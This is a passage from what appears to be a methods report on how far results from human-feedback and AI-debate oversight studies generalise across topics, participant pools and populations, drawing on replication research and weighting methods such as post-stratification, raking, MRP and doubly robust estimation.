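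A study can legitimately leave out variation between questions if its conclusion is only about the questions it used. Similarly, when Kishore treated the three AI models in the worked example as the only ones of interest, reliability rose from 0.93 to 0.98. It rose because the claim no longer covered other models, not because the scores had improved.

Having too few topics can limit a study more than having too few questions. Suppose that debate's effect varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 15 points. A study of ten topics then has a standard error of at least 15/√10 = 4.7 points for the average effect, however many people and questions it includes. For a study of one topic, the minimum is 15 points. All 121 claims that Rahman and colleagues tested with human judges are about COVID-19, and they tested climate claims only with AI judges. Their 10-point lead with human judges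 could therefore be precise for COVID-19 and still reveal little about debates on tax or computer code.

A study with one topic can't estimate how much the effect varies between topics, and a study with a few topics can estimate this only very roughly. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance in strictness between three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Having the same three models score more texts would hardly narrow that interval.

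Carro and colleagues divided each of their ten topics into ten subtopics and tested whether the benefit of debate spread from one subtopic to another. Eighty-nine people read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about a different one within the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered about the subtopic they had read about. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, but the 95% interval for this accuracy, which allows for differences between topics, runs from 49% to 67%. That range includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the result is compatible with no benefit as well as with a full one.

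In all ten topics, the true general statement is also that scientists have achieved or are making progress on something, such as controlled nuclear fusion or images of black holes, and the false one is that they have not or cannot. If reading a debate only made people more willing to believe in scientific progress, their accuracy would rise on all ten topics and fall on topics where the claim of progress is false. Researchers could detect this by adding a few topics on which the sceptical answer is correct, but not by adding more people or more subtopics of the same kind.

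## What replication research shows about moving results between samples

Psychologists and economists have repeated hundreds of published studies on new groups of people. Human-feedback researchers have done this much less, so the older fields are the best available guide to how much a result tends to change between pools. In those fields, effects usually vary little between ordinary participant pools if the materials stay the same, and vary more if researchers change the materials. Few projects have tested people very unlike students and online workers.

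### Results that differ between societies

In *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan argued that psychologists were drawing conclusions about humanity from an unusual minority. In leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007, 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. Henrich and colleagues called such societies WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and reviewed experiments that compared people from them with people from elsewhere.

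In the 1960s, researchers tested people in 16 societies on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They varied the lengths until participants saw the lines as equal. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers in the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion.

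Results from the ultimatum game differ between societies. In the game, one person offers to share a sum of money and a second person accepts or rejects the offer. If the second person rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants in industrialised countries, mostly students, typically offer 40–50% and often reject offers below 30%. In some small-scale societies, people made low offers and nobody rejected them. In almost half the societies studied, people also became more likely to reject offers that were too generous, which researchers had not seen among undergraduates.

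The illusion is an effect, which researchers could not detect in two of the 16 societies, while the size of an offer is a level. Repeating either experiment at ten American universities would probably have produced consistent results without showing how much results differed in the rest of the world.

The review doesn't show how common such large differences are, because experiments across many societies were rare. Henrich and colleagues expected a full count to show many similarities between populations.

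### Many Labs 2

In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate 28 published psychological findings to measure how much results vary between samples. They recruited 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. They tested each finding in about half the samples, using nearly identical online materials that local teams translated where necessary.

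Fifteen of the 28 findings replicated, meaning the new data showed a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The median effect fell from 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications.

The findings that failed to replicate were mostly weak or absent in every sample. If differences between populations explained the failures, those findings should have worked in some samples and not in others. Only two of the 13 failed findings varied significantly between samples, compared with nine of the 15 that replicated.

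An effect that is zero everywhere can't vary between samples, so including findings that failed to replicate makes effects look more uniform than real ones are. But a real effect can vary in size and still have the same direction across samples. For example, people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful. The size of this effect varied a great deal between samples, but it averaged 1.75 standard deviations, and an effect half that size would still be large.

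Klein and colleagues also calculated that the choice of finding accounted for 78% of the variation in effect sizes and the choice of sample for 0.4%. The first figure is high partly because the project included both very large effects and null ones. The second measures only whether some samples show larger effects across all the findings. If a sample has an unusually strong effect for one finding and an unusually weak one for another, that interaction is part of the remaining 21%, along with chance variation.

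Klein and colleagues estimated the variation between samples separately for each of 28 findings. For 19 of them, they estimated almost no variation beyond what chance would produce. Whether people were tested in a laboratory or online also made little difference. Only one finding differed significantly between the two settings, and it showed no overall effect.

WEIRD and less WEIRD samples differed significantly on three findings. In one, people in the WEIRD samples on average associated the north of a city with wealth, while people in the other samples did not. Klein and colleagues suspect that the association depends on where rich people live locally. If so, adjusting the result for nationality would correct for the wrong trait.

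### Whether the samples were different enough

Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues doubt that Many Labs 2 could have detected most cultural differences. Their critique, *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (2024), counts all three authors of the WEIRD paper among its own. They make several objections:

- Americans made up 39% of the participants, and most recruitment took place through universities and MTurk, which favour educated people with internet access.
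- On an index of cultural distance from the United States, the average participant's country scored lower than Germany.
- Participants counted as members of the culture where they took part, although up to 61% of those at some sites were migrants.
- Splitting countries into two categories put Chile with Germany and Sweden, but Uruguay and Costa Rica in the other group.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues then simulated studies with similar samples and a typical effect of 0.35 standard deviations in the US. The comparison of WEIRD and less WEIRD samples detected the difference 4% of the time if the effect was half as large in the most culturally distant countries, and only 28% of the time if the effect vanished there.

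Finding few cultural differences is therefore weak evidence that few exist. When the team reanalysed the real data with a continuous measure of cultural distance, the overall conclusion hardly changed, as expected with such low statistical power. They interpret the results as preliminary evidence of moderate cultural influence. But their simulations assume that only culture makes effects vary between samples, and the real samples could differ in other ways.

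In *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) separated the variation in results due to the population, the study design and the analysis. Differences in design and analysis each added at least as much uncertainty as chance in sampling participants, while differences in population added less. The population estimate came from 70 multi-laboratory comparisons, but only two earlier studies had isolated the effect of design.

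Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and colleagues, in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, objected that such an estimate depends on which populations researchers sample. In their *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al.* (2025), Holzmeister and colleagues agreed that the samples came mostly from WEIRD countries and might understate variation elsewhere, but disputed their critics' evidence about how large that variation is.

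The case for using convenience samples is stronger within one country. In 2018, Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix compared 27 pairs of survey experiments, each made up of a study and its replication on a different kind of sample, such as a national sample and MTurk workers. They wanted to explain why earlier work had found that average effects usually matched. Either effects hardly varied between people, or they varied with traits unrelated to who joined the convenience sample. Effects were mostly similar across demographic groups, which supports the first explanation. This is encouraging for studies that recruit through online panels, although a short survey experiment demands much less of participants than judging a technical debate.

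### Why a replication can fail when the people are alike

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report a much wider test from the SCORE research programme. They tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and succeeded with 151 (55%). The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications if each paper counts equally, or from 0.24 to 0.13 if each claim does.

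A drop like this can occur even if the effect is the same in every population. The median original study had 206 observations, and at that size a correlation must reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, such a study can produce a significant positive result only if chance exaggerates the effect by more than a third. A replication will then tend to find a smaller effect. SCORE selected only positive claims, so some decline was to be expected.

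Replications can also miss real effects. SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect as large as the original, but one with the median sample of 545 observations would detect a correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time.

Different analysts can reach different conclusions from the same participants' data. In another part of the programme, at least five analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 34% of the reanalyses produced nearly the same effect size as the original paper, and 74% reached the same conclusion.

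Small changes in procedure can also change the size of an effect. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* describes a study of how people learn categories, which originally found an effect of 1.49 standard deviations. The first replication found 0.17, and a researcher who stopped there might have attributed the drop to differences between the participants. Lewis and Frank, who ran the replication, then removed several minor differences between their procedure and the original, and their closest replication found 0.71.

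To show that the population matters, researchers would need to give the same materials to both populations and test the difference between the two effects. Tyner and colleagues did not examine whether differences between the original studies and the replications explained their results, so SCORE can't show how many replications failed because the population changed.

### Predicting the result of the next study

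Between-study heterogeneity is variation in the true effect from one study to another, beyond the variation that chance produces. Researchers usually measure it as $\tau$, the standard deviation of the true effects. If $k$ studies find an average effect $\hat{\mu}$ with a standard error $SE$, a common formula for the range likely to contain the true effect in a new, similar study is

$$\hat{\mu}\pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\tau^2+SE^2}$$

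This is the 95% prediction interval. The multiplier $t_{k-2}$ is close to 2 when there are many studies and larger when there are few.

Suppose ten experiments find that debate beats consultancy by 10 points on average, with a standard error of 2.5 and a standard deviation between settings ($\tau$) of 7. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 5 to 15 points, so debate clearly helps on average. But the 95% prediction interval for a new setting, using the multiplier of 2.31 for ten studies, runs from −7 to 27 points. Debate has about an 11% chance of doing worse than consultancy in the next setting. Even with hundreds of experiments, the prediction interval would still run from about −4 to 24 points, because more studies make the average more precise but don't reduce the real variation between settings.

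A few studies can establish little about this variation, as the four real comparisons of debate with consultancy described earlier show. The standard errors below are calculated on the assumption that all judgments are independent.

| Comparison | Debate's lead (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 10 | 5.4 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | −2 | 6.4 |
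| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 10.1 | 3.2 |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.9 | 6.2 |

The weighted average is about 8 points. The best estimate of $\tau$ is less than 1 point, which suggests that debate's lead is very consistent, but these four results are also compatible with a $\tau$ of about 20. The formula gives a prediction interval from −2 to 19 points, which is too narrow because it treats the estimate of $\tau$ as exact.

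A prediction interval applies only to studies like those used to calculate it, so ten experiments with students can't show how much results would vary among doctors.

Heterogeneity depends heavily on whether studies use the same design. Stanley and Doucouliagos (2019) contrast the high heterogeneity in their survey of more than 12,000 psychology studies with the low heterogeneity in Many Labs 2. One likely reason is that published studies of a topic use many different procedures, whereas the Many Labs 2 teams shared one procedure for each finding.

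*Competition and moral behavior* (2023) isolates the effect of experimental design. Different research teams devised 45 experiments to test a single hypothesis, and the organisers randomly assigned participants to them, so the groups differed only by chance. The results varied far more than chance would explain, even when the organisers analysed every experiment in the same way. About 73% of the variation between the estimates came from real differences between designs, as calculated from the published test statistic.

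The psychologist Tal Yarkoni makes a related criticism in *The Generalizability Crisis*. Researchers often draw conclusions about a broad idea after testing it with a few materials, and their statistics don't account for the variation between materials, just as Rahman and colleagues didn't account for the variation between claims. Many Labs 2 also has this limitation, because its teams used nearly identical materials for each finding.

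The Stockholm School of Economics, where two of Holzmeister's co-authors work, says their study implies in practice that published standard errors should be roughly doubled. For Rahman and colleagues' 10-point lead, this would widen the 95% interval from about 4–16 points to between −2 and 23. This adjustment is crude and comes from other fields, but it gives an idea of how much uncertainty a single design can hide.

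### What to expect from human-feedback studies

Replication research is least helpful for predicting how often people will prefer a given model. Many Labs 2 mostly measured effects, and an effect can be the same in two countries where people's average answers are far apart. Henrich and colleagues left personal values out of their review because researchers already expected those to differ between societies. Many choices between chatbot answers depend on such values. The consistent effects in Many Labs 2 are therefore no reason to expect that a model that contractors preferred 85% of the time will do as well with other people.

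Oversight experiments are more like the studies in Many Labs 2, because they also compare conditions. If one online panel judges more accurately after debate than after consultancy, another panel in the same country will probably show a similar advantage with the same questions and arguments. Many Labs 2 gives much less reason to expect this of professional overseers, because its participants were 22–23 years old on average and its short tasks did not require specialist knowledge.

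It is less clear whether published oversight effects would shrink as much in replication as SCORE's did. Small studies that report a significant advantage for debate are likely to exaggerate it, as underpowered studies generally do. But oversight researchers have also published several null results, so significance may have had less influence on what was published than in the fields SCORE covers.

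The evidence on design gives oversight researchers a reason to vary the procedure as well as the people. Debate experiments differ in the number of rounds, whether judges can ask questions, and whether judges can trust the quotations. Researchers who repeat one protocol with a thousand new judges learn little about other protocols.

Unlike most psychologists, researchers who test AI systems study something that keeps changing. Tyner and colleagues ask whether a replication of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as an example should use Obama again or the current president. The answer depends on what the original claim was about. Similarly, repeating a GPT-4 debate experiment with GPT-4 tests the original result, while using a current model tests whether the result still applies. If the replication with a current model gets a different result, either the new judges or the new model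 could be the reason.

Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning new judges to read either the original debates or debates between current models. If the new judges do as well as the original judges on the old debates but worse on the new ones, the change of model is the more likely cause. This works for experiments like Carro and colleagues', where judges read a finished debate. It would not work as well for Michael and colleagues' story debates, because new judges can't question the debaters in a saved debate.

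## Reweighting results to another population

Researchers can sometimes correct for an unrepresentative pool without recruiting anyone new. They give more weight to raters from underrepresented groups and less to those from overrepresented groups, so that the pool resembles the target population in age, education or other recorded traits. This can remove a large error, but it makes results less precise. Reweighting can also increase the error if the raters differ from other people with the same traits.

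### Choosing the target population

Researchers can't calculate weights until they decide whose preferences or judgments they want to estimate. The main candidates are the system's users, everyone it affects, the general public, and qualified experts.

Users are the natural target population for most questions about a product, because its answers affect them. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants through Prolific and argues that all adults would have been the wrong target. AI use rises with education and falls with age, so weighting users to resemble all adults would give extra weight to groups in which few people use AI. Users also differ by product, with an average age of 33 for people who mainly used Claude, 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini. But people who dislike current chatbots may have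 stopped using them, so a developer who consults only users may never learn what would suit non-users.

Some systems mainly affect people who never use them. If an employer screens job applications with a chatbot, many of its mistakes harm the applicants. Coyne draws on the philosophical view that often only people in a particular social position can foresee how a decision will harm them. A pool meant to find such harms therefore needs a wide range of people rather than a proportional sample. A random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population.

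Coyne favours letting the public decide how chatbots handle political controversies, such as whether to say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Although that question has a factual answer, Coyne thinks that refusing to give it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Weighted ratings from volunteers could estimate public opinion on the issue. They would be a poor basis for the decision, because its authority depends on how the raters were chosen, and weighting doesn't give anyone else a chance to take part.

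Representativeness is the wrong aim for many factual questions, because public opinion doesn't determine their answers. Suppose pharmacists make up 20% of a pool and pick the correct dose of a medicine 95% of the time, while the other raters pick it 45% of the time. The correct dose gets 55% of the votes. If researchers weight the pool to match a public in which 1% are pharmacists, it gets only 45.5%, so the majority is wrong. A study of how often ordinary people notice a wrong dose would still need ordinary people, because its conclusion is about them.

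A single chatbot answer can raise several of these questions at once. Coyne recommends that developers collect separate feedback on each question from raters suited to judge it. Pharmacists could check the dose in a medical answer, a representative sample could judge whether the wording is offensive, and the company could set the tone itself.

### Post-stratification

The simplest method of weighting is post-stratification. Researchers divide the raters into groups and give everyone in group $g$ the weight

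$$w_g=\frac{P_g}{S_g}$$

where $P_g$ is the group's share of the target population and $S_g$ is its share of the pool.

Suppose 100 raters choose between answers A and B, and the target population is older than the pool.

| Group | Raters | Prefer A | Share of target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 70 | 60% | 30% | 0.43 |
| Older | 30 | 40% | 70% | 2.33 |

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer option A to option B. If the first group makes up 70% of the participant pool and the second makes up the rest, A wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% of the votes. In a target population where those shares are reversed, A wins 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%, so B is the better choice there.

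The weighted result depends heavily on the 30 older raters. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which gives about 57 here. The 95% margin of error rises from about 10 percentage points to 13.

Weighting therefore reduces bias but adds random error. With these 100 raters, it reduces the typical error only if the two age groups differ by more than about 11 points. With 1,000 raters in the same proportions, the threshold is about 3 points. Many of the demographic differences described earlier are only a few points, so weighting a small pool by age or sex can easily increase the typical error.

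### Weighting an effect

The same calculation works for effects that researchers have measured in each group. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 among sceptics. Weighting these figures by each group's share of another population gives an estimate of the advantage in that population. The intervals below treat every session as independent.

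| Target population | Debate's advantage (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80% mainstream, 20% sceptical | 0.8 × 15.2 + 0.2 × 4.7 = 13.1 | 5.9 to 20.3 |
| 20% mainstream, 80% sceptical | 0.2 × 15.2 + 0.8 × 4.7 = 6.8 | −0.5 to 14.1 |

Debate looks almost twice as useful in the mostly mainstream population, but this comparison is only as reliable as its two inputs. The study did not establish that debate's advantage depends on judges' beliefs. If the advantage doesn't depend on them, the best estimate for both populations is the overall figure of about 10 points.

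The calculation also applies only to people like the judges. Rahman and colleagues selected people with firm views on either side, so someone who accepts vaccines but has doubts about masks may belong to neither group. An electorate or workforce would contain many such people, and the study has no estimate for them.

### The general formula and its assumptions

With more than one trait, researchers calculate the effect for every combination of traits $x$ and average over the target population:

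$$\text{effect}_{\text{target}}=\sum_x P_{\text{target}}(x)\times \text{effect}_{\text{pool}}(x)$$

The same formula gives a level when a win rate or an average score replaces the effect. Both versions require that researchers have recorded every trait that matters and that the pool covers every combination of those traits. Estimating an effect also requires that the original experiment assigned participants to methods at random.

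*Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (Frattini, Torkar and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a common problem in software engineering research. Researchers want to know how much AI helps professional programmers find defects in code, but they mostly recruit students. If AI helps inexperienced people most, an experiment on students overstates its benefit to professionals.

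The team simulated 1,000 programmers and an experiment that about 175 of them joined, with experienced programmers less likely to take part. The team tried to recover the true average effect, 16.7, in 50 runs. Simply comparing participants with and without AI greatly overestimated it. The team then used two versions of the formula. One gives more weight to participants whose experience made them less likely to take part. The other models how performance depends on experience, with and without AI, and applies those models to the whole population.

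The weighting and modelling versions were both roughly right on average, but the weighted estimates varied far more from run to run. A few experienced participants had very large weights, so the result depended heavily on how those few performed. The modelling version avoids this problem, but its estimates can be inaccurate if the models have the wrong functional form. All the programmers were simulated and experience was the only trait that mattered, so the test could not show how well either method works when unrecorded traits also matter.

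### Raking

Post-stratification on several traits requires knowing the population size of every combined group, such as older graduates. Researchers often know only the separate totals for age and education. Raking adjusts the weights to match the age totals, then the education totals, and repeats until both match.

Suppose a pool of 100 raters has the make-up shown in the first column below, and the target population is 40% young and 40% graduates.

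| Group | Raters | After matching age | After matching education | After repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young graduates | 50 | 28.6 | 16.7 | 17.3 |
| Young non-graduates | 20 | 11.4 | 21.8 | 22.7 |
| Older graduates | 20 | 40.0 | 23.3 | 22.7 |
| Older non-graduates | 10 | 20.0 | 38.2 | 37.3 |

Matching education slightly disturbs the match on age, so the steps have to be repeated. At the end, each older non-graduate counts almost 11 times as much as each young graduate, and the effective sample size is about 51.

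Raking matches the target population's totals for age and education separately, but keeps the pool's relationship between the two. If older people in the target population are much less likely to be graduates than this relationship implies, groups defined by both age and education will have the wrong sizes. This error matters only if age and education affect preferences in combination, for example if older graduates have distinctive tastes.

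No census counts AI users, so Zou also had to estimate their numbers. Pew Research Center surveys give the share of people who use AI by age and by education, but not for combinations of the two. Zou estimated a rate for each combination, then multiplied it by the census count of adults in that group. For example, if 60% of a group of 10 million adults use AI and 15% of a group of 20 million do, the target population contains 6 million people from the first group and 3 million from the second.

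Raking the 1,999 respondents to these age and education totals reduced the effective sample size to about 1,800. Also matching on industry reduced it to about 1,300. Zou chose not to match on income or employment in the main results, because nobody had directly measured AI use by those traits and the estimates would have rested on a strong assumption. The respondents were real, but the survey is more an application of raking than a test of it, because no official record of AI users' habits existed to compare the results with.

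### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Dividing a pool by many traits soon produces more groups than raters. Six age bands, five levels of education, two sexes and 50 states make 3,000 combinations, so even 1,000 raters would leave most of them empty. Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, fills the gaps with a statistical model. Kennedy and Gelman (2019), in *Know your population and know your model*, describe the steps:

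1. Record the traits of everyone who takes part.
2. Find or estimate how many people in the target population have each combination of traits.
3. Fit a model that predicts the result for every combination, including those with few or no participants.
4. Average the predictions, weighting each combination by its size in the target population.

The model borrows information from other groups when a group is small. In a simple version, the estimate for a group of $n$ raters is

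$$\frac{n}{n+k}\times(\text{the group's own average})+\frac{k}{n+k}\times(\text{the average for similar groups})$$

where $k$ is the variance between individuals divided by the variance between groups. If true win rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 10 points, $k$ is about 25. Suppose similar groups choose answer A half the time. If four of five raters in a group choose A, the model estimates 55% for that group. If 80 of 100 do, it estimates 74%.

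Kennedy and Gelman recommend the same approach for effects, using a model that lets the effect vary between groups. This would make the debate estimates less extreme. If the true advantage of debate averages 10 points across belief groups, with a standard deviation of 5, the two results move towards that average, to about 12.9 points for mainstream judges and 7.0 for sceptics. The estimates for the two populations then become 11.7 and 8.2, instead of 13.1 and 6.8. Researchers have to choose or estimate the standard deviation, and two groups are far too few to estimate it well.

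Kennedy and Gelman doubt that MRP would help much in an experiment with about 50 people divided between conditions. The estimates would be very noisy or would mostly reflect the researchers' prior assumptions. Many oversight experiments are about this size.

Kennedy and Gelman demonstrated the method on personality scores from 8,665 Americans who had taken an online test. Only 34% were male, compared with 49% of the US population, and 60% were aged 13–25, compared with 20%. There is no official record of Americans' personality scores against which to check the adjusted estimates. Kennedy and Gelman also cite a study that found MRP effective for a large, unrepresentative political poll. Political pollsters can check their adjustments against election results, but researchers who study chatbot preferences have no equivalent check.

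### HUMAINE's adjustment

Petrova and colleagues used a form of MRP to rank the 28 chatbots in HUMAINE for the US and UK public. If $\theta$ is a chatbot's general score and $u$ its adjustment in each age, ethnic or political group, its score for the whole population is

$$\theta^{\text{pop}}=\theta+\frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(\sum_g w_g^{\text{age}}u_g^{\text{age}}+\sum_g w_g^{\text{eth}}u_g^{\text{eth}}+\sum_g w_g^{\text{pol}}u_g^{\text{pol}}\right)$$

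where $w_g$ is each group's share of the population. Dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one.

Weighting results to a whole country can change a chatbot's score little even when age matters a good deal, because the gains and losses across age groups partly cancel out. Suppose a chatbot's only adjustments are +0.3 among people aged 18–34, 0 among those aged 35–54 and −0.3 among those aged 55 or over. If these groups make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population, its score falls by only 0.017. Against a rival with the same general score and no adjustments, it would win 49% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. For an app used only by the youngest group, its score would rise by 0.17 and it would win 59% of those comparisons.

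The formula needs only the separate totals for age, ethnicity and politics, which are easier to find than the number of people with each combination. The tradeoff is that the model can't capture preferences specific to a combination of traits.

HUMAINE also averages scores instead of votes. The two methods can put different answers ahead if one group has much stronger preferences than the other, as in the earlier example of a divided pool. The difference is small when the groups' preferences are similar.

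Petrova and colleagues used real raters but had no independent sample of the public to check the adjusted ranking against. They did not adjust for gender or education. The weights also can't correct for differences between Prolific members and other people of the same age, ethnicity and politics.

### Weighting the training data

Weights can change what a model learns as well as the results researchers report. In the example with 70 young and 30 older raters, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the unweighted votes would score A 0.16 higher than B. Trained on the weighted votes, it would score B 0.16 higher than A.

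In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a simple way to reweight results to another population by copying labels from underrepresented raters.

1. Calculate each group's post-stratification weight.
2. Multiply all the weights by the same number so that they are close to whole numbers.
3. Round them, and include each label that many times in the training data.

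In their test, each social media post had six labels from one type of rater and three from another, although the population was evenly split. The labels therefore needed weights of 0.75 and 1.5, respectively. Multiplying these by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the team copied each label from the smaller group once. This produced 12 labels but added no information. Their effective sample size is about eight equally weighted labels, fewer than the nine the team started with.

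Rounding can also leave the balance slightly wrong. In the example with 70 young raters, the weights become 1 and 5.4. Rounding the larger one to 5 makes older raters 68% of the weighted pool instead of 70%.

Eckman and colleagues used real labels for 3,000 tweets to simulate two types of rater. For each tweet, they started from the share of real raters who had called it offensive, then made one type less likely to call it offensive and the other more likely, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. They trained a language model on balanced, unbalanced and corrected labels, then tested it on other tweets.

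For offensive language, the corrected model predicted the share of people who would object about as well as the model trained on balanced labels. Without the correction, predictions got worse as the two types of rater disagreed more. But the models' yes-or-no verdicts were about equally accurate. Lowering an accurate prediction from 70% to 60% makes it a worse estimate of public opinion but doesn't change the verdict. A developer who compared only verdicts could therefore miss the effect of an unbalanced pool.

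PAIR did not improve predictions of hate speech, which was much rarer in the data. It showed signs of helping when the team looked only at tweets that had closely divided the real raters. The simulation was also a best case, because rater type was the only cause of disagreement apart from chance, and the team knew everyone's type. PAIR has a similar purpose to weighting a reward model's training data, but the experiment did not test reward models or comparisons between answers.

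### Weighting towards experts

If the target is expert judgment, matching raters' ages or nationalities may help very little. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) instead learn the weights from a smaller set of comparisons that represents the judgments they want.

One reweighting method repeatedly calculates how a reward model's error on a target set would change if a training comparison counted slightly more. It then increases the weights of comparisons that would reduce the error and decreases the weights of those that would raise it, without needing any record of who the raters were.

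The team tested the method on 155,577 real votes from Arena. The target was a set of science, mathematics and coding comparisons labelled by qualified people or by checks against known answers. On held-out comparisons, the method reduced the reward model's average error by 15%, from about 0.68 to 0.578. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.693 on this measure, so the unweighted model was barely better than guessing. With reweighting, the model's typical confidence in the correct choice rose from about 51% to 56%.

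This is useful for building a specialised reward model, but it does not show that the method identified votes from qualified people. It may have mostly picked out prompts about science and code. Developers also need a trustworthy target set. The one used here had 6,796 comparisons for learning the weights. If the experts who labelled it were unrepresentative of their field, the weights would reproduce their views.

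### Adding simulated raters

Guerdan and colleagues combine weighting with ratings from an AI model. The model rates content while playing a persona, such as a woman of 60 with a university degree. Such ratings are cheap enough to cover the whole target population, but they are often wrong. The method of Guerdan and colleagues uses the human ratings to correct them:

1. Train a prediction model on the human ratings. It predicts a rating from the rater's traits, the content and the persona's rating.
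2. Use it to predict ratings for the target population, and take the average.
3. Calculate the prediction errors for the people who actually gave ratings, and average them with weights that make those people and the content they rated resemble the target.
4. Add the weighted average error to the average prediction.

If the average prediction is 70 out of 100 but people gave ratings 6 points lower than predicted on average, after weighting, the final estimate is 64. In symbols,

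$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\hat{\mu}_i+\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s}\hat{\alpha}_j\,(Y_j-\hat{\mu}_j)$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is a predicted rating, $Y$ a human rating and $\hat{\alpha}$ a weight. The first sum covers $N_t$ cases from the target and the second $N_s$ cases from the pool.

The weights also account for raters who drop out. If a kind of case is twice as common in the target population as in the pool, and 80% of the raters assigned to it finish, each completed rating gets a weight of 2/0.8 = 2.5. Cases without a rating get a weight of zero.

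Statisticians call this method doubly robust because it can work if either the predictions or the weights are good. If the predictions are right on average for every kind of case, their errors cancel out whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the correction removes the predictions' average error. When both are imperfect, the estimate can still be accurate if the product of the two errors is small enough.

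Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, DICES and an entirely artificial dataset. In the PRISM test, the conversations were real but GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings. In the DICES test, people supplied the ratings, but the team simulated the unrepresentative sampling and the dropouts. For the main results, the team also created the persona ratings by adding errors to the ratings they were meant to imitate.

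Coverage in the table below is how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average, which should be about 95% of the time. The results are averages over many levels of sampling bias, dropout and persona quality.

| Method | PRISM error (100-point scale) | PRISM coverage | DICES error (4-point scale) | DICES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted human average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
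| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Personas alone | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Prediction model alone | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Doubly robust, standard weights | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, improved weights | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

On PRISM, weighting alone produced an average error nearly 20 times that of the unweighted average. The weights had to account for the text of each conversation as well as the rater's traits, and such weights are hard to estimate and can become extreme. The standard method estimates two quantities and divides one by the other, which magnifies any errors. An improved version estimates the ratio directly.

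The best method's intervals were nearly as reliable as intended on PRISM but missed the true average 14% of the time on DICES, the only test with human ratings. They reached the intended reliability on both datasets when the personas' ratings correlated at 0.65 or higher with the ratings they imitated. Real AI personas were less accurate in another DICES test, where GPT-5's ratings correlated at 0.43 with people's. Several models still gave intervals about as reliable as those from artificial personas with a correlation of 0.6.

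The main reason to worry about using crowdworkers is that they may differ from other people with the same recorded traits. The DICES test could not show what happens if they do, because all its human ratings came from the same pool of raters.

### Groups missing from the pool

If a group has no raters, researchers can calculate only a range for the target population unless they make further assumptions. Suppose raters under 65 choose answer A 60% of the time, and people aged 65 or over make up 20% of the target population but none of the pool. A's overall win rate could be anywhere from 0.8 × 60% = 48%, if no older person would choose it, to 68%, if they all would, so researchers can't tell which answer the majority prefers. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) would produce a single figure for the older group, but that figure would come from the model's assumptions about how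 preferences change with age.

### Raters who are unlike their own group

Weighting treats the raters in a group as typical of that group. In the example with 70 young and 30 older raters, suppose all the older raters use chatbots daily, but half of older people in the target population rarely use them and would choose A 70% of the time, not 40%. Older people as a whole would then choose A 55% of the time, and A's true win rate in the population would be 56.5%. The unweighted result of 54% is 2.5 points too low, while the weighted result of 46% is 10.5 points too low because weighting by age gave more influence to the unusual older raters.

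If the researchers had recorded how often people used chatbots, they could have seen that the pool had no older people who rarely used them. Without that record, they can still calculate how strongly an unrecorded trait would need to be related to a result to overturn it. If a trait were 30 percentage points more common in the target population than in the weighted pool, it could eliminate a 10-point advantage for debate only if debate helped people with the trait about 33 points less than it helped others.

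The Facebook vaccine survey described earlier had this kind of problem despite its size. *The US COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey* compares its first 20.2 million responses with census estimates.

| | Unweighted | Weighted | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 66.3% | 52.3% | 50.8% |
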